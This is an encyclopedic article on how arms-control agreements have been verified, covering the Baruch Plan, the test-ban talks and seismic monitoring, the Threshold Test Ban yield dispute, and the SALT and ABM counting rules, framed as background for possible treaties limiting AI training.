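# Arms-control precedents for verifying restraint, from nuclear treaties to artificial intelligence

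## What verifying restraint means

In arms control, potential enemies agree to limit their weapons or what they do with them. Since 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), joined in some cases by most of the world's other states, have negotiated more than a dozen such agreements on nuclear weapons alone. Much of the bargaining was about how each party would know that the others were complying. Researchers now ask the same question about agreements to limit artificial intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses the nuclear record to examine how states might check limits on the training of large AI models. The vocabulary of verification comes mostly from nuclear arms control.

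### Arms control and disarmament

In the early 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that aim to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it occurs, or to lower the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, calls this the most widely accepted definition.

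Schelling and Halperin's use of the word "cooperation" was surprising. According to Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Americans of the 1950s treated military policy and disarmament as separate subjects, if not opposed ones. Even hardened cold warriors would grant that Washington and Moscow had some common interests, but Schelling and Halperin found such interests in military policy itself, where most people saw pure conflict. They reasoned from the fear of surprise attack. If striking first brings a large advantage and war already looks likely, even a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Both governments would be safer if neither could gain much by going first.

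Arms control need not mean fewer weapons, whereas disarmament reduces or abolishes them. Michael Krepon's *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) summarises the 1961 book's view that arms control could entail more of some types of weapon and fewer of others, and that the arrangement could be tacit. Arms control does have to be mutual, so the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* excludes the disarmament that the United Nations imposed on Iraq in the 1990s.

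Jervis also sees a weakness in the theory's assumption that the two states are interchangeable, each afraid of the other. If one of them is simply aggressive, they may still share an interest in avoiding all-out war, but good arms control and good military policy will often diverge. Governments want to verify a rival's restraint largely because they rarely know for certain which kind of rival they have.

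### The weapons

A long-range nuclear weapon can reach the other side's territory on a land-based intercontinental missile, a submarine-launched missile, or a heavy bomber. The warhead is the part that explodes. The launcher is the underground silo, submarine tube, or mobile land vehicle that the missile is fired from. Negotiators usually call a weapon "deployed" when it is ready for launch rather than in storage.

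Some missiles carry several warheads, each able to strike a separate target. These warheads, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), increase the fear of surprise attack. An attacker with one warhead per missile uses up at least one missile for every silo it destroys, but a missile with ten warheads might destroy ten silos, each holding a missile with ten warheads of its own. Defences that intercept incoming warheads can also increase this fear, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after being struck first.

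Limits on weapons are hard to verify because the dangerous object is not the visible one. A satellite can photograph a silo, but its images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Treaties address this with counting rules, which are conventions that set what the parties count and how much each item counts for.

### Monitoring, verification and what comes after

Specialists distinguish verification from monitoring and compliance policy, though people use the word loosely for the whole process of checking. Monitoring is collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification is judging whether that party is keeping the agreement. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* places this judgement at the political level. Compliance policy covers what to do if the party breaks the agreement.

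Suppose monitoring produces a satellite photograph of a large new pit beside a missile base. Analysts compare the photograph with older ones and with intercepted signals, and conclude that the pit is probably a silo but might be a storage bunker. Political leaders then have to decide whether the treaty forbids such a pit and whether the evidence is strong enough to show that the rival has broken it. If they decide that it has, they can raise the matter in a consultative commission (a standing body in which the parties settle such questions), build something in response, or leave the treaty. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service, describes the same sequence and calls the decision about compliance essentially political. Inspectors do not make that decision. Ifft notes that they may report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation",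 partly because the verdict may depend on information they have not seen.

Verification depends on the treaty's wording. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped deployed strategic warheads without an agreed definition of which warheads counted. The United States and Russia therefore could not verify the cap, even though they still had inspectors at each other's bases under an older treaty.

Correctly judging that a country has violated a treaty also does not guarantee a response. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts argued during the 1970s and 1980s that the United States would catch the Soviet Union cheating and then do nothing, because it lacked either the weapons or the will to respond. If they were right, better satellites would not have made the treaties worthwhile.

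### Two ways of being wrong

A government monitoring a rival can miss a violation or falsely accuse the rival of one. A missed violation leaves the forbidden weapons in place. A government that falsely believes a threat has gone will also stop looking for other remedies, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) pointed out, and a partner that knows it can escape detection has a reason to cheat. As examples of false accusations, Ifft recalls Cold War enforcers who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that where distrust already exists, some suspicion remains even after the accused is cleared.

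Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other because evidence comes in degrees. A tremor on a seismograph could be a small earthquake or a small bomb test, and somebody has to decide how suspicious a tremor must look before the government accuses anyone. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes this choice with two probabilities. The hit probability is the chance of an accusation when the other side has violated the treaty, and the false-alarm probability is the chance of an accusation when it has not. Both rise when the government requires less evidence, so with the same instruments it usually has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations. A more thorough system, which collects everything the old one did and more, can raise the hit probability while lowering the false-alarm probability.

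O'Neill objects to rating a verification system by its chance of detection alone. In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, described an intelligence scale on which "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation. A government could score 100 per cent by treating any evidence, however weak, as proof of a violation, but the treaty would collapse under the resulting accusations.

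Prior belief matters as well, and the rule for it is Bayes's theorem. In terms of odds:

(odds of a violation, given the evidence) = (probability of the evidence if the rival is cheating ÷ probability of the evidence if it is complying) × (odds of a violation beforehand)

If an image is five times as likely to appear when the rival is cheating, an official who thought the chance of cheating was 50 per cent should raise that estimate to about 83 per cent after seeing it. A colleague who started at 5 per cent should raise it to about 21. Both have reasoned correctly, but they will disagree about what to do. In O'Neill's model, the government should accuse when the odds of a violation exceed the harm of accusing an innocent party divided by the benefit of accusing a guilty one. Two officials who agree on the odds can therefore still disagree about whether to accuse if they weigh the harm and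 benefit differently.

Oddly, O'Neill also found that better monitoring can leave a government less sure whether an alarming image shows cheating. A rival that knows the monitoring has improved is less likely to cheat, so the image is more likely to be a false alarm. O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification that left little ambiguity. His model is deliberately simple (one watcher, one possible cheater, yes-or-no choices), and it proves that the effect can happen, but not how often it does. Still, the result seems a fair answer to anyone who treats ambiguity as proof of a bad system.

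Monitoring can show that a party has broken a treaty, but no amount of it can prove full compliance, because violations may remain hidden. Conservative critics in the United States liked to say that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which SIPRI dismissed as a tautology. Because the statement is true of every rival and every treaty, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

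It is less clear whether checking builds trust. SIPRI described an experiment in which students supervised two workers with equal output but watched only one closely. Nearly all the supervisors came to trust the other worker more, apparently because the closely watched one might have been working only because of the supervision. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that Washington and Moscow learned to resolve questions together through 15 years of inspections under the 1991 START treaty. This evidence is more relevant than a student experiment, but relations between the two governments had also improved for other reasons, and it is hard to say how much of their confidence in each other came from the inspections.

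### Violations that matter, and breakout

Perfect verification is impossible, so governments have had to decide which violations they can accept missing. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration preferred "effective" verification, which also covered violations that gave the Soviet Union no military advantage but would make the United States look weak if it ignored them. In practice the two standards were similar. When Paul Nitze defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate in 1988, he promised high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force undetected.

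Small violations matter less when arsenals are large, so tolerating them can make military sense. SIPRI discusses a proposed ban on making new nuclear explosive material. Its designers thought it enough to detect secret production above a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years, and one per cent a year would hardly upset the military balance. But such a threshold can still be politically hopeless. One per cent of that stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and Harold Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably find himself on the front page of the *New York Times*.

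Timing matters as much as size. Breakout is a rapid move beyond agreed limits before the other side can respond. If a rival needs two years to build a force that would change the balance, and the verifier needs one year to prepare an answer, the verifier must detect the effort within the first year. A rival could shorten its two years by secretly storing finished missiles, as American planners feared the Soviet Union might do with mobile missiles built before START took effect. A rival could also prepare openly. Ifft points to the worry that a state might use a lawful civilian nuclear programme to get within reach of a bomb, then withdraw from the treaty that forbade it from building one. Even if inspectors reported every step accurately, the warning might come too late.

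A verifier can deter cheating without being certain of detecting it. SIPRI observed that someone designing a detection system might insist on a 90 per cent chance of success, while a government considering cheating might be deterred by a 30 per cent chance of being caught. The chance of detection a system should be built to achieve depends on how hostile the parties are and how serious the consequences of getting caught would be.

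### The basic tools

States do most of their monitoring from outside each other's territory, using their own satellites, radars and other sensors. These are called national technical means, a phrase that dates from a 1972 treaty on missile defences, according to SIPRI's *Verification*. Governments would run these systems even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence.

A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it has and where. Rivals have obvious reasons to lie in one, but declarations still help because they give analysts specific claims to check. Without a declaration, an analyst who finds a missile in a forest learns only that it exists. If the other side has declared all its missiles and promised to keep them at named bases, the same missile is evidence of a violation.

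On-site inspection sends foreign or international inspectors to a facility under agreed rules. They can count, measure and look under covers. Some treaties have let them stay permanently at a factory gate. Under managed access, the host can shield secrets unrelated to the agreement, because each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information, according to War on the Rocks.

Cooperative measures make the other side's monitoring easier. A party may give notice before it moves a missile, leave destroyed equipment in the open for satellites to photograph, or build its nuclear-armed bombers to look different from its other bombers. It may also refrain from encrypting telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

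No treaty has had to depend on any one of these tools being perfect. A government that wants to hide a missile from satellites may need a special building, which costs money and may attract attention. Hiding the missile can also leave the government's own generals less sure that it will work.

The agreements below used very different combinations of these tools. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the nuclear agreements from the first test ban to the expiry of the last treaty between the two largest nuclear powers.

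| Agreement | Signed | What it limited | Main means of checking | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | National technical means | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons to further states | Declarations and international inspection | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each, later one | National technical means | Ended after US withdrawal in 2002 |
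| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | New launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means | Expired 1977 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspection system | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic sensors, later also on-site measurement | In force |
| SALT II | 1979 | Launchers and bombers, with lower ceilings for MIRVed missiles | National technical means, helped by cooperative measures | Never ratified; lapsed in the mid-1980s |
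| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Declarations, on-site inspection, national technical means | Ended 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | The same, plus open telemetry | Expired 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Deeper cuts in deployed warheads | On-site inspection, national technical means | Never in force |
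| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | All chemical weapons | Declarations and international inspection | In force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | All nuclear explosions | International sensor network; on-site inspection once in force | Not in force |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 | None of its own | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Declarations, on-site inspection, national technical means | Expired February 2026 |

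## Inspection disputes from the Baruch Plan to the test bans, 1946–1990

The first attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control began less than a year after Hiroshima, while the United States was still the only country that had them. In January 1946 the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states. The American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan at the commission's opening session on 14 June.

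### The Baruch Plan

Most of the plan came from a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal had finished that March. The consultants had to deal with the fact that making reactor fuel and making bomb material begin with the same steps, so an inspector who visits a national uranium plant learns little about what its owner intends. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, records that the consultants opposed relying on inspection. They proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from governments.

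Baruch's speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would survey and control the world's uranium and thorium. It would manage every plant able to make bomb material in dangerous quantities, spread those plants around the world, and license harmless uses of atomic energy. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more about bombs than any violator. Baruch argued that its monopoly on dangerous plants would help inspectors, because one in anyone else's hands would be "an unambiguous danger signal" and nobody would have to argue about its purpose. This was a clever solution, but it required governments to give up an industry that many of them hoped to build.

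Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues thought of the plan as a warning device. They estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. In that time, the other members could go to war against it with conventional weapons. Baruch estimated the warning at three months to a year and thought that was too short. He wanted penalties fixed in advance that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed penalties, apparently because they considered them politically unworkable at the time, but President Truman sided with Baruch. Removing the veto was an odd demand for the United States to make, because it had supported the veto when governments were drafting the UN Charter so that others could not order American forces into a war.

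### Who gives up what first

On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy the existing ones within three months. A committee would then study how to make sure everyone complied. He rejected any change to the veto.

The United States had all the existing bombs, and under the Soviet sequence it would have disarmed within three months, before anyone had the right to look for a secret Soviet programme. According to Wu, the Soviet Union itself recognised that nothing could guarantee that a second agreement, on control, would follow the first. Vannevar Bush, who helped supervise the wartime bomb project, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. In July Truman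 wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

The American sequence was no more acceptable to Moscow. The Authority would have started by surveying raw materials, which meant foreigners prospecting across Soviet territory. Meanwhile, the United States would have kept its bombs and perhaps made more. Acheson's covering letter stated that the plan did not require an end to American production at the outset, and the United States never promised anything more specific than to destroy the bombs once effective safeguards existed. The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could also read its reassurance to Americans that all the operating plants would still be in the United States if the system broke down during the transition.

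In principle, the two governments could have traded in small steps, each giving up a little and checking the other before going on. The UN resolution that created the commission called for such stages. But the American monopoly on the bomb and Soviet secrecy were both hard to give up gradually. When the commission discussed what to do with the bombs, it could not even agree on a definition of "destruction". The American delegate argued that the real danger was the nuclear fuel, which would remain after the bombs were dismantled and would need to be controlled. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control apart from destruction.

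Soviet diplomats softened their position on inspection, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that their position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for international inspection bodies. The Soviet proposals on atomic plants allowed periodic visits to declared sites but no resident inspectors. Most of the commission complained that the proposals virtually ignored undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to build bombs in secret.

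At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, since Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years after the talks, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. This is one diplomat's recollection, but it fits the date of the programme. Wheeler finds that by early 1947 the Truman administration expected nothing from the negotiations and was continuing them for their public effect.

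### The Conference of Experts

A ban on testing nuclear weapons looked easier to check than a ban on owning them, because an explosion is hard to hide. The public was also pressing for a test ban. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, codenamed Bravo, was about twice as powerful as expected. Its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, and one of them died.

The two governments immediately disagreed again about whether a test ban or its controls should come first. Moscow wanted to stop testing and set up controls later, arguing that inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. Washington wanted the controls first. In 1957 Soviet negotiators unexpectedly accepted monitoring posts on their territory before a treaty, and the following April President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries"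 to political decisions. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that Soviet officials took this phrase to mean the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans intended the meeting to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a high-ranking diplomat, whereas the Americans sent scientists and three junior observers from the State Department.

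The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The delegates soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and tests in the ocean from sound travelling through the water. But a deeply buried explosion releases no debris, and the only signal that reaches a distant observer is a tremor in the ground, which earthquakes also produce.

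The experts' one accepted way of telling explosions from earthquakes was to look at the first ground movement from the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore rules out an explosion. With a weak tremor, though, background noise can hide the first movement, and a small earthquake may look no different from a small bomb. Western experts also pointed out that a host country's technicians could easily make a bomb look like an earthquake by switching a few wires to reverse the recorded direction.

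The experts also had very little data. Before the conference there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). Even the data from that test were disputed. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales note that the same instrument picked up many tremors of similar size that day, so it was hard to tell which one was the explosion.

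The number of monitoring posts needed depended on the size of the smallest explosion they had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to detect explosions in the atmosphere, and would have left underground tests to existing earthquake stations. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown (later defence secretary), calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations worldwide, with a reading of first motion required at five stations. The Soviet side called this unacceptable. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts, which he believed could identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a system similar to Penney's and declared it technically feasible to build "a workable and effective control system", as quoted in Physics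 Today.

The delegates agreed on Penney's network, but it would leave unidentified about ten per cent of the tremors as strong as a five-kiloton bomb. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 of these a year and the Americans 100, and the conference's report gave both figures as a range. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to identify them. Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member, which would have let a suspected country block its own inspection. The conference did not resolve the disagreement.

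Edward Teller, the physicist who most prominently opposed a ban, complained that the experts had ignored deliberate cheating. He compared the contest to one between a bootlegger and the police, in which the bootlegger has a great advantage. American physicists gave his complaint some support in 1959, when they calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would send out a much weaker tremor. Data from the American underground tests of late 1958 also suggested that the experts had been too hopeful about detecting small explosions. Soviet diplomats had treated the experts' report as settled, so they saw each American revision as a retreat from an agreement.

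### Three inspections or seven

The three nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) began negotiating a full test ban in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the others followed. By early 1963 the main dispute had narrowed to the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, and Washington asked for seven. They had not settled how the inspections would work either, but the number attracted most of the attention.

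War on the Rocks argues that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. Some rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose the monitoring posts report 100 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose their sites at random. Three inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of visiting the test site, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If five of the tremors are secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one test site rises to about 14 per cent with three inspections and 31 per cent with seven.

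The figure of 100 was the high estimate for all the continents together, and inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, both of which would have improved the real odds. But a team sent to the right district might still not have found the hole, which would have lowered them. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but whether seven is enough and three too few depends on how much a government minds getting caught, which these figures don't measure.

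Inspections also carried a security risk for the host. A team looking for a test site would travel through areas that the Soviet Union kept closed, and Soviet officials had long regarded inspection as a cover for espionage. Still, a difference of four visits a year could hardly have exposed the country's military secrets or made secret testing safe. Even if the two leaders had settled on five, Kennedy would have had to get a treaty through a sceptical Senate, and the inspection procedures would have remained to be negotiated.

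Negotiators got around the inspection dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments wanted to show that they could cooperate, and the deadlocked test talks gave them a way to do so. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, uses this as his example of why delegations should keep meeting even when they are making no progress. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow took ten days to agree on a short treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could monitor those places from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It also addressed public alarm about fallout. The three foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

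The 1963 treaty, which excluded underground tests, did little to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. Richards and Zavales argue that the pessimism of 1963 was also mistaken, or at least short-lived. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the network the experts had recommended. With it, they could have done about ten times better.

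This criticism is slightly unfair to the negotiators, because much of the improvement in seismic detection came from research that the superpowers funded because the talks had failed, and from recordings of tests that a full ban would have prevented. Better instruments would have left fewer tremors unexplained, but the negotiators would still have had to decide how many to inspect. Even so, if Richards and Zavales are right, the governments gave up a full ban partly because of a technical weakness that lasted about five years.

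### The Threshold Test Ban and the wrong formula

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An explosion that large is easy to detect, but its yield was difficult to measure from thousands of kilometres away. Verifying the limit required such a measurement, which always involves some error, whereas verifying a ban on all tests requires only a judgement about whether an explosion took place.

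Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of its seismic waves. They take explosions of known yield, plot magnitude against yield, and fit a line:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

They can then read the yield of an unknown explosion off the line. American seismologists knew the yields of many explosions at the Nevada test site. For that site, the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a = 3.87 and b = 0.86.

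The main Soviet test site was near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the rock is hard and the mantle below is cool and stable, so seismic waves lose little energy. The mantle under Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of that energy, so the same bomb produces a smaller magnitude there. For Semipalatinsk, seismologists eventually arrived at a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. A lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. Under the Nevada formula, that magnitude corresponds to about 370 kilotons.

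| Actual yield at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kt | 5.72 | about 140 kt |
| 100 kt | 5.95 | about 260 kt |
| 150 kt | 6.08 | about 370 kt |

These results are approximate, because the two formulas use slightly different magnitude scales and other fits to the Nevada data give other figures, but the error is large. Anyone using the Nevada formula would have judged every Soviet test above about 53 kilotons a violation. In O'Neill's terms, the false-alarm probability for a country testing lawfully near the limit would have been close to one.

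Scientists knew about the problem before the treaty existed. *Seismic magnitudes of underground nuclear explosions*, published in 1973, inferred that explosions in eastern Kazakhstan moved the ground about three times as much as explosions of the same yield in softer rock. It warned that yield estimates could be badly wrong without careful calibration for each site.

American officials subtracted an allowance for Soviet geology before applying the Nevada formula, and the dispute was over whether they subtracted enough. A small shortfall matters because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. In the example above, the correct allowance is about 0.34 of a magnitude unit. An analyst who subtracts only 0.2 will still estimate the lawful 150-kiloton test at nearly 220 kilotons.

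In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report that made several charges of Soviet cheating, including that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, though he conceded that the evidence for this was ambiguous. Many seismologists outside the government, and some who worked for it, thought the yield estimates were too high. In Physics Today, Evernden and Marsh (1987), a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey and a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, called the difference between the Nevada and Soviet test sites a "magnitude bias". They explained that the Nevada formula was known to be reliable in Nevada because the government had declassified enough American yields to test it, but that differences in the crust and upper mantle made it misleading at the Soviet sites.

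The bias was itself only an estimate, because no American had independently measured the yield of a Soviet weapon test. Defenders of the accusation could reasonably worry that a generous allowance for it might excuse real violations. Under the 1974 treaty, the two governments would exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration, but only once both had ratified it. The Senate did not approve the treaty in the 1970s, and the Reagan administration refused to seek ratification until it had better verification. The accusation therefore helped to delay the exchange of data that could have tested it. Meanwhile, both governments said they were observing the limit.

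The United States and the Soviet Union broke the deadlock by measuring each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists did this at a test in Nevada in August, and American scientists at one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans preferred to measure yield close to the explosion instead of relying on distant seismometers. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so they could calculate the yield from its speed through the nearby rock. Soviet officials trusted seismic measurement more, and the experiment helped their case too, because seismologists now had a Soviet explosion whose yield both sides had measured on site.

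Soviet figures for some older tests also became available. Ringdal (1989) compared them with recordings from NORSAR, a group of seismic stations in Norway, and found that another kind of wave, which travels through the Earth's crust, could potentially give very accurate yields. He also found that P-wave measurements were biased differently in the north-eastern and south-western parts of one Soviet test area. A formula for Semipalatinsk as a whole was much better for estimating Soviet yields than one for Nevada, but it could still give inaccurate results.

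Even a perfectly calibrated formula gives yield estimates with some scatter, because the rock differs from one hole to the next. If the errors are as likely to be high as low, the estimate for a test of exactly 150 kilotons will be above the limit half the time. Calibration removes the systematic error, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations remains.

In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol. For the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each could measure the explosion with cables at the site or record it at seismic stations inside the other's territory. Above 35 kilotons, each could send inspectors to examine the rock around the bomb. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear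 test that October, so American inspectors never used the protocol to measure a Soviet bomb.

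## SALT and the limits that satellites could check, 1969–1979

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Disagreements over inspection had helped prevent a full test ban six years earlier, and Moscow still refused to let foreign inspectors into its missile fields. By 1969, however, both countries had satellites that regularly photographed the other's territory. The negotiators looked for limits that each side could check by satellite, which shaped much of what the agreements covered and what they left out.

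### Which weapons to count

The Soviet delegation wanted to limit every weapon that could reach the other side's homeland. This definition included American aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers, but not the hundreds of Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. The American delegation wanted to count only the long-range forces that each country kept for striking the other. The Soviet argument had merit, since a bomb does the same damage whether the aircraft carrying it took off from England or Montana. But the United States kept these "forward-based systems" abroad to defend its allies, and bargaining over them with Moscow would have alarmed those allies. *SALT II*, a Department of Defense history of the later talks, records that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the issue critical to American relations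 with NATO.

The delegations also disagreed about missile defences. Moscow wanted a separate treaty on them first. Washington refused to separate them from offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union was building land-based missiles quickly while the United States had stopped adding to its own. The American missile-defence programme was the main thing Washington could trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up.

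Early in 1971 Kissinger began negotiating privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, without telling Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would work on a treaty limiting missile defences and agree at the same time on some limits on offensive weapons. The Soviet Union got the separate treaty it wanted, the United States got a link to offensive missiles, and the Soviet side set aside the issue of forward-based systems for the time being. The private talks broke the deadlock in the official ones but left unclear whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines. The negotiators settled that question only in the last weeks before the two leaders met in Moscow.

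### The ABM Treaty

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972. It let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each area (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. This was a small concession, since in 1972 the Soviet Union had not started a site at a missile field and the United States had not started one at Washington.

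A hundred interceptors could not stop a large attack, so the worry was that one side would quickly expand to a nationwide defence. Interceptors are small enough to hide, but the radars that guide them are enormous buildings that take years to construct, and a satellite can watch the work from the first excavation. The treaty therefore restricted radars. Department of State (1972), the letter submitting the treaty to Nixon, explained that for radars with electronically steered beams, the negotiators multiplied the average power emitted, in watts, by the antenna's area, in square metres. Outside the permitted areas and test ranges, neither side could build such a radar with a product above three million, except for early warning, tracking objects in space, or verification. An antenna of 100 square metres emitting an average of 30,000 watts would be at the limit. Analysts could estimate the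 area from photographs and the power from the radar's signals.

A large early-warning radar can also help guide interceptors. Under the treaty, new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so that they could detect an attack but would be of little use in defending the interior. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, later became the best-known breach of this rule. The parties also agreed not to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles.

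### Freezing the silos

The second document of May 1972, the Interim Agreement, froze offensive missiles for five years. The parties agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972. The text gives no number for these missiles, and the figures usually cited are American counts of the launchers finished or under construction at the time. A protocol gave the figures for submarines.

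| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any exchange | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710, on 44 submarines | 950, on 62 submarines |

The higher submarine limits did not raise the totals, because each country had to give up older launchers to reach them. The United States could go from 656 to 710 submarine launchers only by giving up 54 older land-based ones, and the Soviet Union had to dismantle an older launcher for each one above 740 (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). In all, the Soviet Union could have 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710. The Pentagon history gives the American submarine limit as 744, but the protocol's figure is 710, which matches 656 plus 54.

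The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A finished missile can be stored in any large shed, and no photograph would show how many a factory had made. A silo takes many months to build and requires a deep hole, a lot of concrete, a heavy door, a fence and a road. Submarines are also hard to hide during fitting-out, and an analyst can count their missile tubes. Counting launchers gave a fair idea of how many missiles a country could fire at once, though not how many it owned.

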